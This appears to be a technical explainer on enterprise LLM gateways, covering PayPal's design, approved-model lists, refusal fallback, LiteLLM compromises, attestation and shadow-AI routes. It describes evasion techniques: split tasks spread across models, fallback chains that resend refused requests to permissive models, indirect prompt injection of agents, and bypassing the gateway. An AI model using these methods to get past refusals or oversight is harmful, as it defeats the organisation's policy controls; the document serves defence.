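# Policy enforcement in multi-model LLM gateways, and how tasks split across models evade it

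## What an LLM gateway is and what it can enforce

An LLM gateway is a proxy server between an organisation's users or programs and the large language models (LLMs) they call. It applies the organisation's rules to each request, forwards what the rules allow to a provider (the company or internal service that runs the model) and keeps a record. Many vendors say "AI gateway", and Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* finds that the two names usually mean the same thing. Gateways are now ordinary commercial products. Microsoft released one as a standalone cloud service in November 2026, covering models from several providers (InfoQ, *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service*, 2026).

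### One call, there and back

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to find out why a test fails. Without a gateway, the tool would send the request straight to a provider. With one, according to Anthropic's documentation, the tool sends the request to the gateway's address, along with a credential that the gateway issued to that developer. The request contains far more text than the developer typed, because coding tools resend their standing instructions, the descriptions of their tools and the conversation so far on every turn, as Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues note in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), an account of PayPal's gateway.

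The gateway first identifies the caller from the credential. It then reads the name of the requested model, which in the most common formats is in the body of the request, next to the prompt. It checks that name against the approved-model list, which holds the models and endpoints that people may call, and against any rules about who may use what. If the caller has permission and there is budget left, the gateway attaches the organisation's own key for the provider. This key is a brokered credential, which the gateway obtains and uses for the caller, who never sees it. The gateway then sends the request, translating it first if the provider expects a different format from the one the tool uses.

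The model sends its answer back in fragments as it produces it. The gateway passes them on, counts the tokens (the pieces of words that providers charge for) and records who called which model and what the call cost. Claude Code then acts on the answer on the developer's machine, perhaps by opening a file or running the test again, and reports the result to the model in a new call. The gateway receives only the information about the work on that machine that the new call contains.

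### Why organisations adopt one

A single team with a single provider may do better without a gateway. Langfuse, which sells one, acknowledges that a gateway adds delay, another point of failure and another system to run. Large organisations seldom have just one team and one provider. The sign-in company Okta found that by June 2026 most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform at once, and its count excludes companies that reach models through a central gateway. In the customer data behind Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, OpenAI's share fell from 75% to 63% in a year, although the number of customers using OpenAI more than doubled. Customers seem to have been adding providers more than switching between them.

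Sasidharan and colleagues describe the problems that arise when each application connects to each provider separately. Long-lived keys spread through the organisation, and nobody can revoke them centrally or trace a call to the person who authorised it. Code written for one provider's format must be rewritten to use another's model. Costs build up on separate keys, without a budget or an early warning. Each team logs calls and protects data in its own way, so the security department can't review everything in one place.

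A gateway fixes these problems by putting everything in one place, which is also its main danger. It holds or can obtain the credentials for every provider, so anyone who breaks into it can get them all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists attacks on deployments of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, among the methods of opportunistic criminals. An organisation that rents its gateway also has to trust the operator. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a dishonest gateway could swap in a cheaper model or alter an answer while everything looks normal to the caller. The same paper cites a survey of 428 commodity LLM routers that found malicious code inserted into the instructions models return to programs, and one theft from a wallet the researchers had set up as bait.

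### Three kinds of policy

An *access policy* sets who may use which model and how much they may spend. The gateway needs only an identity, a model name and a list to apply it, and the decision will be correct as long as the identity is correct and the list is current. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) reports that at Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, committees set the thresholds and the gateway enforces them without relying on anyone's self-discipline.

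A *data policy* specifies what may leave the organisation. It might cover card numbers, patient records or unreleased source code. To enforce it, the gateway has to judge text, and it will make mistakes because the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in the next. Sasidharan and colleagues say their own detector reduces exposure but cannot guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out. Still, the evidence of a violation, such as a card number, is normally in the prompt itself.

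A *use policy* sets out what people may do with the models. It might forbid writing malware or ranking job applicants. This kind of policy is the hardest to check because it concerns purpose, which a request need not reveal. If someone asks outright for malware, the model will often refuse without help from a gateway. Requests that could have an innocent purpose are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity it reports in a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website.

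OpenAI banned accounts that it connected to Russian-speaking criminal groups. After its model refused their plainly malicious requests, they asked for pieces of code that were harmless in themselves. OpenAI believes they then assembled the pieces elsewhere, though it could not verify what happened off its platform. An honest programmer might have sent some of the same requests word for word, and no classifier can tell identical texts apart. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the request, such as the sender's other requests, their job, or what they do with the answer. This limitation makes it possible to evade enforcement with a *split task*, a forbidden task divided into requests that are each permissible alone.

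OpenAI responds by looking for patterns of behaviour across many interactions. An organisation can try the same with its gateway's records, but Langfuse notes that these show what an application sent and what it cost, not why.

### The people a gateway faces

The most common violator is probably a careless employee. They might paste a customer's file into a prompt to save time, or try a new, unapproved model. They don't hide what they're doing, so even simple checks have a fair chance of catching them.

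A malicious insider has the same valid login and knows the rules. Insiders can learn from each refusal and spread their work over several days and models. An outsider with a stolen account or key looks much the same to the gateway, since the credential is genuine. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca et al., 2026) puts malicious and compromised users into a single class of adversary. Credential theft requires a different investigation and leaves different clues, mostly departures from the real owner's habits, which are easy to miss. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that criminals it suspects of ties to the ShinyHunters extortion group had used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

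When a company builds a chatbot or writing aid on top of a model, requests from the public may reach the gateway under the application's credential rather than an employee's. OpenAI tells developers to expect that some users will eventually try to use their application for things its policies forbid.

An agent, a program in which a model chooses steps and carries them out with tools, can also be hijacked. If it reads a web page or document in which an attacker has planted instructions, it may follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection. The resulting calls come from an honest employee's account through an approved tool, and the employee may not know about them. A login check will correctly identify the employee's account but won't reveal that an attacker caused the calls.

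### What the organisation sees and what a provider sees

An organisation with a gateway sees its own users' calls to many providers. It can tell when someone asks one company's model for a script and later asks another company's model for a related one, and it can look up that person's job. It can't see what the same person does with a private account, and it can compare them only with its own staff and customers.

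A provider, by contrast, receives calls from many customers, so it can recognise a method it has seen before. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy, and from them it catalogued 482 distinct attack techniques. Few organisations could assemble anything similar from their own traffic. But a provider sees only calls to its own models, a limit that Anthropic acknowledges in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. This limit matters because attackers may use different models at different points in their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes. OpenAI had earlier discovered that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI says Anthropic's published report made the connection possible.

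A gateway gives an organisation a clearer view of its own traffic but can make it harder for the model provider to tell users apart. The gateway may forward all traffic under one shared credential, so a thousand people look like one customer. OpenRouter, which runs a hosted gateway, warns that when requests carry no user identifier, a provider's block on one person can affect the whole account. The remedy is to give each user a stable, meaningless code. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a gateway can pass this code to the provider, which can then act against one user without learning who it is. OpenAI recommends such codes but does not require them. If an organisation omits them and repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and may then cut off the whole organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days.

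### Three conditions for enforcement

What a gateway can enforce depends on three conditions. An access policy needs the first, and a data policy needs the first two. A use policy needs all three, at least to stop anyone who splits a task.

1. **Every call passes through the gateway.** This is harder to arrange than it sounds. A study by the security company Snyk covered 3,044 enterprise environments, and nearly half of the companies had declared no AI models in their code at all; they used AI through outside services, packages and tools, as Help Net Security reported in *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026). Some exceptions are there by design. Anthropic's own gateway requires a person to sign in through a browser, so for automated build jobs with nobody present Anthropic advises a direct connection to the provider.

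2. **Each call can be read.** An organisation may decide against this for good reasons. The gateway at Fontys records usage without logging content, which protects students and staff and is quite enough for budgets and access rules. It also means that nobody can go back later and see what a suspicious series of requests was about. Reading a call as it passes and keeping a copy are separate decisions, and an organisation can choose the first without the second.

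3. **Calls by one actor can be linked.** The gateway needs a linking key, an identifier such as a staff login by which it attributes requests to one actor. Not every identifier will do. Claude Code labels its requests with an agent ID, but it generates a fresh one for each helper agent it starts, and Anthropic warns operators not to treat that ID as a person.

The sections that follow take these conditions in turn.

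### Measures

Experiments on monitors report several figures. *Recall* is the share of real violations that a monitor flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real violations. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate requests or sessions that it flags.

A monitor can do well on two of these measures and badly on the third. Suppose a gateway handles 10,000 sessions a day, 10 of which break the use policy, and its monitor flags 9 of those 10 along with 1% of the legitimate sessions. Recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. But 1% of 9,990 is about 100, so reviewers have to check about 109 flagged sessions to find 9 violations, a precision of about 8%. Because violations are rare in most organisations, a false-positive rate that looks tiny in a paper can produce more alerts than reviewers can handle.

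The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per request or per session. If a check wrongly flags 1% of individual requests and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one request in about 40% of legitimate 50-request sessions.

The *attack success rate* is the share of forbidden tasks that an attacker completes in a test. It does not necessarily equal one minus recall. An undetected attack can still fail because the models' answers were poor. And if a monitor flags only the last of ten requests, the attack counts as detected when recall is calculated, even though the attacker already has nine answers and most of the work is done.

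## Setting up the gateway and its list of approved models

The fullest public description of a working gateway comes from PayPal. Sasidharan and colleagues, the engineers who run it, report that as of September 2026 more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications used it to reach over 100 models, and it carried about 200 billion tokens a day. PayPal had first tried an off-the-shelf proxy, which routed basic requests but at the time could not carry live voice traffic, apply rules based on who was calling, or enforce budgets for people and departments. PayPal therefore built its own gateway on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. The engineers' evaluation covers speed, scale and reliability, and they report no attempt to get around the rules.

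### One request in order

A typical request goes through nine steps.

1. The gateway authenticates the caller. A developer presents a personal token tied to their staff identity, and a business application presents a credential tied to its registration. An internal platform that acts for people presents a short-lived signed token that names the person. The platform can't pick the name, because it gets the token only after that person has signed in through the company's single sign-on.
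2. It reads the model's name from the body of the request, so it has to receive the whole body before it can decide anything.
3. It looks the name up in the registry, a structured catalogue of every model on offer, with each model's aliases, the places where it runs, the formats it accepts and its prices.
4. It tests whether this caller may use this model.
5. It obtains a credential for the provider. This may be a credential for that particular user, a short-lived one limited to the calling application, or the gateway's own cloud identity.
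6. It tests the budget. For each rule, the gateway adds up what the caller has spent this day, week or month on the models the rule covers and divides the sum by the limit. If the result is 1 or more, a blocking rule refuses the request.
7. It translates the request into the provider's format, if the formats differ.
8. It forwards the request and passes the answer back, translating each fragment as it arrives.
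9. It counts the tokens, prices them from the registry, adds the cost to the caller's total and writes a record.

The gateway authenticates the caller before looking up the model, so a stranger can't use error messages to learn which models the company has. It also runs the access test before fetching the brokered credential, so it never fetches a key for a forbidden model.

The gateway returns HTTP status 404 both when an employee asks for a model that doesn't exist and when they ask for one they may not use. In both cases the message says that the model was not found or is not available. If the replies differed, anyone with a login could discover a hidden model, such as one in a restricted trial, by guessing names. The gateway logs the real reason for its operators, but developers can't tell a typing error from a ban without asking someone.

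In PayPal's benchmark, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, at up to about 2,260 requests a second. But the benchmark covers only the core path. Requests went to a synthetic provider that always took 110 milliseconds, every simulated user shared one credential (so the gateway could authenticate from memory), and the measurement left out all work on the response. Sasidharan and colleagues say production overhead depends on which policies and features a workload uses. The figures are good evidence that access rules add little delay, but they don't measure how long inspecting content takes.

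### When a part of the gateway fails

Any check can break, and the builder has to decide in advance what happens to the request when it does. To *fail closed* is to refuse a request when the check on it cannot be completed. To *fail open* is to let it through. PayPal uses both, along with some behaviour that is neither:

| What fails | What PayPal's gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that makes access decisions | Refuses requests |
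| One access decision | Refuses that request |
| One budget decision | Refuses if the budget is in force; otherwise logs the error |
| Data-loss prevention, where a use case requires it | Does not send the request |
| The metrics service | Lets traffic continue |
| Loading an updated set of rules | Keeps the last working version |
| The registry or rules at start-up | Does not start |

The check fails closed because access rules would otherwise silently stop working during an outage. A malicious user could also exploit a check that fails open by overloading it. But failing closed makes the whole company's use of AI depend on the decision service, so PayPal has to keep that service running through software updates and machine failures. PayPal reports 99.999% availability for the gateway.

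Keeping the last working version of the rules is a compromise, because if an administrator bars someone and the update doesn't load, that person still has access. PayPal's management interface shows the saved version and the enforced version separately, so an administrator can check whether a change has taken effect.

### Rules as code, and shadow mode

PayPal writes its rules in the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine for policy decisions. This practice is known as *policy as code*. The gateway gathers the facts, including the caller's place in the organisation, the model and the money already spent, and passes them to the engine. The engine returns a decision and changes nothing, so the same facts and rules always produce the same decision. Engineers can therefore test rules automatically and preview changes without affecting live traffic. When PayPal replaced an older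 engine, it ran the two side by side and checked that their decisions matched.

The rules name leaders in the organisation instead of listing teams. A rule applies to everyone who reports to a leader it names, directly or indirectly, so when a team moves, its permissions move with it.

New rules run first in *shadow mode*, in which the gateway evaluates them on real traffic and logs the result but blocks nobody. PayPal does this because its budgets count money spent earlier in the period, before the rule existed, so a monthly cap switched on in the third week can immediately block everyone already over it. Administrators can also test a draft rule against current usage before enabling it.

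Shadow mode is useful for finding rules that would block honest people, but it is a poor test of whether a rule stops a determined evader, who has no reason to change tactics until something blocks them. An organisation also risks leaving a rule in shadow mode indefinitely, where it provides no protection.

A gateway needs limits on who can change its rules. At PayPal, a department's administrators can propose spending caps, but platform administrators decide on the ones that need approval. Nobody may approve their own change, and the gateway can tie an approval to the exact text the reviewer saw, which exposes any later edits.

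### What the record contains

For each request, PayPal's usage record holds the caller's identity, the model requested and the model used, the token counts, the cost, the time and the outcome. An earlier design sent these events through an in-memory queue and silently lost some of them when the queue filled up or a caller disconnected. The record now comes from the proxy's access log, which includes interrupted and refused requests. Logging refusals helps investigators because a series of them may be the first sign that someone is testing what the gateway allows.

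The record has no field for the text of the prompt or the answer. A separate metrics service measures a copy of the text as it passes and keeps no content. Like Fontys, PayPal gains privacy but gives up some ability to investigate. An investigator could see that one person called three models within ten minutes and how many tokens each call used, but not whether the calls were parts of one task. The company also could not run a better monitor, developed later, over past conversations.

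To detect split tasks, an organisation therefore has to store text for some time, or read it as it passes and store data derived from it. A monitor could, for example, read the copy that goes to PayPal's metrics service without delaying the answer. But that path fails open, and the monitor could only raise an alarm after the request had gone.

The record also does not show which requests came from the same person when they arrive under an application's credential, unless the application passes on an identifier for each user.

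### Writing the approved-model list

The approved-model list should be an *allow-list*, which permits only the models on it. A *deny-list* blocks only the models on it, so it goes out of date whenever someone releases a model or a new host offers an old one under another name. PayPal's registry lookup works as an allow-list because it returns a 404 for any name that isn't in the registry. Deny-lists are still useful within an allow-list, for instance to keep one part of the company from using a model that others may use.

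Each entry in the list needs more than a model's name, because the same model may run at several providers, in different countries and under different terms for handling data. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* provides a good template for an entry. It defines a route as a provider, a model, an account with that provider, and the network address that the gateway may contact.

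The entry should also identify a version. An alias such as "latest" points to whatever version the provider or host currently chooses, so an organisation that approves the alias approves models it hasn't tested. The next version may be more capable in an area the organisation worries about, or refuse different requests. Pinning a version takes more work, because somebody has to review each replacement before the old version is retired. A reasonable compromise is for the gateway to define its own aliases and point each one at an approved version. PayPal's registry supports such aliases and counts each model's usage under one fixed identifier. Even a pinned version may behave differently over time, because the provider may adjust the safety classifiers around it.

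PayPal applies access rules in layers, and each layer can normally only narrow what the layer above allows. The platform team decides which models are available and which parts of the organisation may use them. A department's administrator can then switch a model off for that department but can't switch on a model that the platform team has locked. The exception is a pilot with full enforcement, where the pilot's own lists decide which models its members may use. An access audit should therefore start with the pilots.

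A new model starts in the registry, unavailable to anyone. A platform administrator can then release it to a short list of named people, with its own spending limits and an expiry date, or to the members of a pilot, before opening it to everyone. Labels save work because existing rules can cover new models automatically. For example, any rules for all models labeled "frontier" also apply to a new model with that label. This makes the label a security setting, since a mislabeled model may not be covered by rules that its reviewers assumed would apply.

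Agents also need a list of approved tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside programs and data. A company needs its own list because the public registry of MCP servers (the programs that provide the tools) does little vetting. According to Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a developer needs only to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain to get a server listed, and nobody has to review the code. They also describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to attackers. A server that was safe when the company approved it can change later, so the reasons for pinning models also apply to tools. Errico and colleagues recommend a private registry or a gateway for tools, and PayPal runs such a gateway alongside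 its model gateway.

The two lists overlap because a tool can itself call a model, so an approved tool could call an unapproved model. The LLM gateway can help check the tool list because its traffic includes the tools that an agent offers to a model and the ones the model calls. PayPal already collects this information to tell developers which tools they never use. The gateway cannot monitor what a tool does once it runs.

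### Approving models as a set

Most approval processes judge one model at a time, so they can approve models that are each acceptable alone but can be misused together. Suppose a company already offers a very capable model that refuses openly forbidden work, and someone asks to add a weaker model that refuses almost nothing. The weaker model seems tolerable on its own because it can't do anything difficult. But a person with access to both can send the difficult, innocent-looking parts of a forbidden task to the strong model and the easy, objectionable parts to the weak one. Adding the weak model therefore changes what people can do with the unchanged strong model. Researchers have tested such combinations, and the discussion of split tasks covers their experiments.

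A reviewer should therefore ask what someone could do by combining the new model with the models they already have. If the combination is risky, the company can limit who uses the new model instead of banning it. For example, security testers may have a good reason to use a model with few restrictions, so the company can give them access as a named group and monitor that group's use more closely.

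PayPal's access rules mostly concern one model at a time, although a pilot's lists can give a group a fixed set of models. Its budget system already keeps a running total for each person and each model, which shows who has used which models this month. A rule could use those totals to require a review when someone who uses a strong model heavily starts using a permissive one. Sasidharan and colleagues don't describe such a rule, and it would also flag many ordinary developers who are comparing models.

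Choosing the approved models carefully won't stop a determined insider, who can run a permissive model on their own laptop. The choice matters more for a hijacked agent, which may be able to reach only the models that the gateway offers, and for people who would use a permissive model if it were convenient but wouldn't set one up themselves.

### Fallback after a refusal

Gateways often send a failed request to a second endpoint or model, a practice called *fallback*. The fallback setting also determines whether a request that one model refuses goes to another, though operators tend to treat it as a reliability setting.

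PayPal's gateway retries a request once, at another endpoint, and only if the connection failed or the service was unavailable. It returns every other error to the caller. PayPal says this avoids adding load while a provider is having problems, but it also means that the gateway doesn't retry refused requests elsewhere. Whether to retry them may come up again, since PayPal plans to add automatic fallback between models.

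Other gateways can go further:

- LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a separate setting for requests that a provider rejects on content grounds. An operator can use it to resend them to another model, including one from another company.
- OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lets the caller supply a list of models in order of preference. By default any error moves the request down the list, including a moderation flag. One example in the documentation goes from Anthropic's latest Claude Sonnet to MythoMax, a small open-weight model. OpenRouter makes this kind of fallback optional because it changes which model answers.
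- Cloudflare, once an operator has set up a fallback, triggers it by default whenever a model request returns an error. A refusal would count if the provider reports it as an error.

With these settings, the gateway automatically sends a refused request to the next model, which an evader would otherwise have to do by hand. The chain is then about as permissive as its most permissive model. An honest user who might have stopped at the refusal may never learn about it. The security team can also lose a useful signal unless the gateway logs the refusal separately.

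Retrying a refused request can be legitimate, because harmless cybersecurity and biology work can set off Anthropic's classifiers, as its *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges. Anthropic offers a fallback that retries the request on another Claude model. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to that model's capability, so a request that it blocks on a strong model may be acceptable on a weaker one. Its *Fallback credit* lists only Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as targets for requests refused by Claude Fable 5.1, and for some kinds of refusal Anthropic recommends no fallback. This is much easier to defend than a chain across several companies, where nobody has determined whether the second model can safely handle what the first one refused.

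Refusals are also easy to miss. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the provider returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, and a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A fallback rule that reacts only to error codes will therefore not fire. LiteLLM supports custom rules that look for the wording of a refusal in the answer and treat it as a failure. Refusals can also be missed in the gateway's records. PayPal's list of record fields includes the status but not the reason for stopping. If the gateway recorded only those fields, a refusal would look like a success, perhaps one with no output tokens. Operators should record the reason for stopping as well.

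Even then, the count of refusals may be too low. After a conversation has fallen back to the second model once, Anthropic can send later turns straight to that model for about an hour. Those turns contain no refusal, although the response still includes the name of the model that answered.

Fallback can also bypass the approved-model list. OpenRouter and Anthropic both let a caller name fallback models in the request body, so a gateway that checks only the main model name and forwards the rest unchanged could approve one model and get an answer from another. Earlier releases of LiteLLM would run a fallback even if the caller had no permission to use the second model. LiteLLM now checks the caller's access to each fallback model and skips any the caller may not use. It also skips a model if the check itself fails. An operator can turn this protection off.

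The safest general rule is for the gateway to return refusals and use fallbacks only for outages. After an outage, it can try the same model at another approved endpoint, or a model that reviewers have judged to be about as strict. If the organisation wants exceptions, it should approve each pair of models and log the model requested, the model that answered and the reason for the change. LiteLLM logs the original model and the number of fallback attempts, but those two fields don't distinguish a refusal from a timeout.

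Test results can suffer from the same confusion. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing tool Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a failed one. Inspect can be set to stop with an error instead, which is a sensible choice when testing models before approval.

### The gateway as a target

Access to every provider's credentials makes a gateway attractive to attackers, and the events of 2026 at LiteLLM bear this out.

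In March, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package that stole keys and passwords. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the gateway itself. Anyone with a valid gateway key, even one with few privileges, could run commands on the machine, and researchers found that a second flaw could remove the need for a key, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). In October, the security company Check Point described two more flaws. One let ordinary users reach administrative functions, and the other could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and expose the providers' keys. Check Point advised confirming that users with limited roles really are limited, not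 just reading the settings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*.

A more serious attack came on October 21. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in a public code repository in May. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked that one. The attacker used the key to reach an internal system and take the GitHub login token of the organisation's owner, then obtained tokens for two more engineers. These tokens were enough to publish a poisoned release.

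The release was on the public Python package index for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so this isn't the number of victims. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud credentials and tried to read the provider keys stored in the gateway's database. About four and a half hours after the first theft, the attacker was testing whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to AI models.

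Several ordinary protections failed or were missing. Installations that pulled the container image tagged "latest" got the malicious version, which pinning to an earlier version would have prevented. LiteLLM had started signing its images after the March attack, but IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains that the attacker made the official release process build from a look-alike repository, so the poisoned packages were signed too. The release process also required a second engineer's approval, but the attacker had a second engineer's token. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed a stricter rule that tied releases to one particular laptop.

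During the investigation, LiteLLM also found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response. A gateway that stores responses may store those tokens too, creating a second collection of secrets. An organisation that keeps conversations to detect split tasks should therefore encrypt them, restrict who can read them and delete them on schedule.

Short-lived credentials, each limited to one application, would reduce the damage from a break-in, because a thief could do much less with one than with a permanent key for the whole company. But an attacker who controls a running gateway can use whatever the gateway can use for as long as they control it.

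### Proving which model answered

An *attested* gateway gives callers evidence about what happened to their requests. It runs the sensitive part of its software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program running there. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* proposes a design in which the caller keeps a list of acceptable programs and sends nothing until the attestation matches an entry.

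Even a known program could send a request to many different models, so the caller also sends a contract. It lists the permitted routes, the routes where a request may start, the failures that allow a move from one route to another, and the maximum number of attempts. The gateway's operator has a policy in the same form, and the protected program allows only what both the contract and the policy permit.

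Suppose a contract says that a request must start at model A and may go to model B only if A times out. The caller would reject an answer from B if the gateway had skipped A, or if A had failed for any reason other than a timeout. Such a contract could enforce the rule against fallback after refusals, provided the program recognises refusals that arrive as successful responses. The program permits no further fallback once the first piece of an answer has been sent, so an answer can't combine output from two models.

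When the response is complete, the program signs a record of the routes it tried, the usage the provider reported, the resulting charge and a cryptographic fingerprint of the response. The caller checks this record against the contract and the text it received. In controlled measurements with one request at a time, the extra work added less than half a millisecond at the 95th percentile. A prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests, each with a single route, so the trial didn't test fallback.

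The proof shows that the gateway contacted the right provider at the right address, requested the right model and passed the answer on unaltered. It can't show which model the provider ran, because the provider's machines are outside the protected area.

Attestation would give some protection against a poisoned release, since the altered program would no longer match the caller's list. That protection disappears if the organisation adds each new release to the list automatically. Only the protected program can read the prompts, so an organisation that wants to check them for card numbers or forbidden uses has to do so inside the protected area, or on the caller's side before encryption.

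## Finding and closing routes around the gateway

A gateway can apply its rules only to calls that reach it. An *unsanctioned endpoint* is any place where someone can reach a model without going through the gateway or without approval. Switching to one can be easy, because most agents let the user change the model's address with a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). If an administrator uses that variable to point a coding tool at the gateway, a developer can change it to point the tool somewhere else.

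### The routes

| Route | Control that closes it | Log that reveals it | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account with an approved provider | Provider setting that admits only the organisation's accounts | Web proxy log | Use on other networks and devices |
| Direct provider key | Firewall rule that lets only the gateway reach provider APIs; revoking the key | Provider's usage report for company keys; proxy log for personal ones | Usually the text of the calls |
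| Reseller or public aggregator | Outbound allow-list, or a block on known services | Proxy and DNS logs | Which model answered; resellers under unfamiliar names |
| AI features inside other software | The software's own administrator settings | The vendor's audit log, if it offers one | Calls from the vendor's servers to a model |
| Browser extension | Browser policy that lists permitted extensions | Browser management inventory | Extensions in browsers the company doesn't manage |
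| Model run locally | Control over which programs may run | Device inventory and process logs | Prompts and answers; models inside virtual machines |
| Personal device | Keeping company data off such devices | Download logs of company systems, at best | Nearly everything |

An aggregator resells many companies' models through one address, so a proxy log shows the aggregator's name no matter which model answers. Some resellers, known as relays, offer a provider's models under a domain name that doesn't suggest any connection to AI.

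Embedded features are awkward because employees may not realise they are using a new AI service. Akamai, which sells security products, gives the example of an approved project-management tool whose summary button sends data to an outside model provider. That call starts on the vendor's servers and never crosses the organisation's network, so the organisation can stop it only through the vendor's settings or contract.

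### How common unapproved use is

The technology site ITWeb reports that 66% of office workers surveyed use AI tools at work that they believe company policy forbids. Wakefield Research ran the survey for PagerDuty (2026), which sells IT operations software, including AI products. It questioned 1,250 office professionals outside IT and technology roles, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. 500 were in the United States and 250 each in the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan.

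Two-thirds of respondents said they *had used* AI tools at work despite believing that policy didn't permit it. That includes anyone who tried a chatbot once, so ITWeb overstates the finding by reporting it in the present tense. Respondents may also have misunderstood the policy, and PagerDuty blames vague corporate policies for much of the problem in its full report.

Another survey shows how much the time frame matters. The security company Anagram asked 500 full-time US employees, and 45% said they had used banned AI tools at work, according to HR Dive. Only 26% of that group, or about 12% of everyone surveyed, had done so in the past week.

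In Fast Company Middle East's *Nearly half of workers using AI at work admit to doing so*, academic researchers report that 58% of the more than 32,000 workers they surveyed in 47 countries intentionally use AI at work. Canale and Soulis report from the same study that 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. The 44% may include people who misused an approved tool, for instance by uploading a confidential file, so it doesn't measure how many people went around a gateway.

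Surveys from other vendors use a looser measure, because they count AI tools that an employer doesn't provide but may well allow. In a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti, almost half of office workers used such tools, and nearly a third kept their use secret, according to ITPro's *Almost a third of workers are covertly using AI at work*. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports on a study IBM sponsored, which found that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs but only 22% rely exclusively on their employer's tools.

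Measurements taken on machines don't depend on what people are willing to admit. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which half of the developers had at least one MCP server installed and some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The share may differ among other employees, and the vendor may have an interest in reporting a high one because it sells tools for finding such software.

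Unapproved use is clearly common, but none of these figures is a good estimate for a particular organisation. A month of the organisation's own proxy logs would be better evidence about the traffic that crosses its network.

### Restricting traffic on the network

The simplest control is an outbound firewall rule that lets only the gateway connect to the providers' API addresses. It works best for servers and build machines, because an administrator can list every outside address these machines need and block the rest. A build job that has to call a provider directly gets a named exception, which makes it easy to find later.

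People's laptops need the open web, so a complete allow-list is rarely practical, and organisations usually rely on a deny-list of known AI services. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, but Canale and Soulis report that it can't discover an application that isn't in the catalogue. Their own catalogue lists 184 places where software can reach a model, including 25 aggregators and seven relays.

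A firewall rule based on addresses also can't separate a company account from a personal one at the same website. To do that, the web proxy has to decrypt the traffic, a practice known as TLS inspection:

1. Device management software installs the company's own root certificate on each laptop, so that the laptop trusts certificates the company signs.
2. When an employee opens an AI website, the proxy connects to the site and gives the browser a substitute certificate with the company's signature.
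3. The browser accepts it and encrypts the request for the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, checks or changes it, encrypts it again and sends it on.

The same technique would expose an employee's banking and medical browsing, so administrators should limit it to the services they need to control.

Some applications reject the substitute certificate. The ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps use *certificate pinning*, so they accept only certificates on a built-in list. According to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a company has to add its own certificate to that list and distribute it through device management. The company can block the apps' domains instead, but then nobody can use the apps, even with a company account.

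None of this affects a laptop on home Wi-Fi unless its traffic still goes through the company's proxy. Forcing traffic through the proxy usually requires software on the laptop, and organisations need to check what happens when that setup fails. For example, Claude's desktop app can take its proxy settings from a file on the network. If it can't download the file, it connects directly, and Anthropic advises organisations that find this unacceptable to block direct connections.

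### Admitting only the organisation's accounts

Once the proxy can change requests, it can add a header (a line of information sent with a web request) that lists the accounts the organisation allows. The provider then refuses requests from any account that isn't on the list.

For Claude, the header is `anthropic-allowed-org-ids`, and its value is one or more organisation identifiers. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* says the check covers the website, the desktop app, API keys and OAuth tokens (credentials a program receives when someone signs in). Personal API keys therefore fail on the company's network, as personal logins do. Anthropic returns a 403 error with the code `tenant_restriction_violation`.

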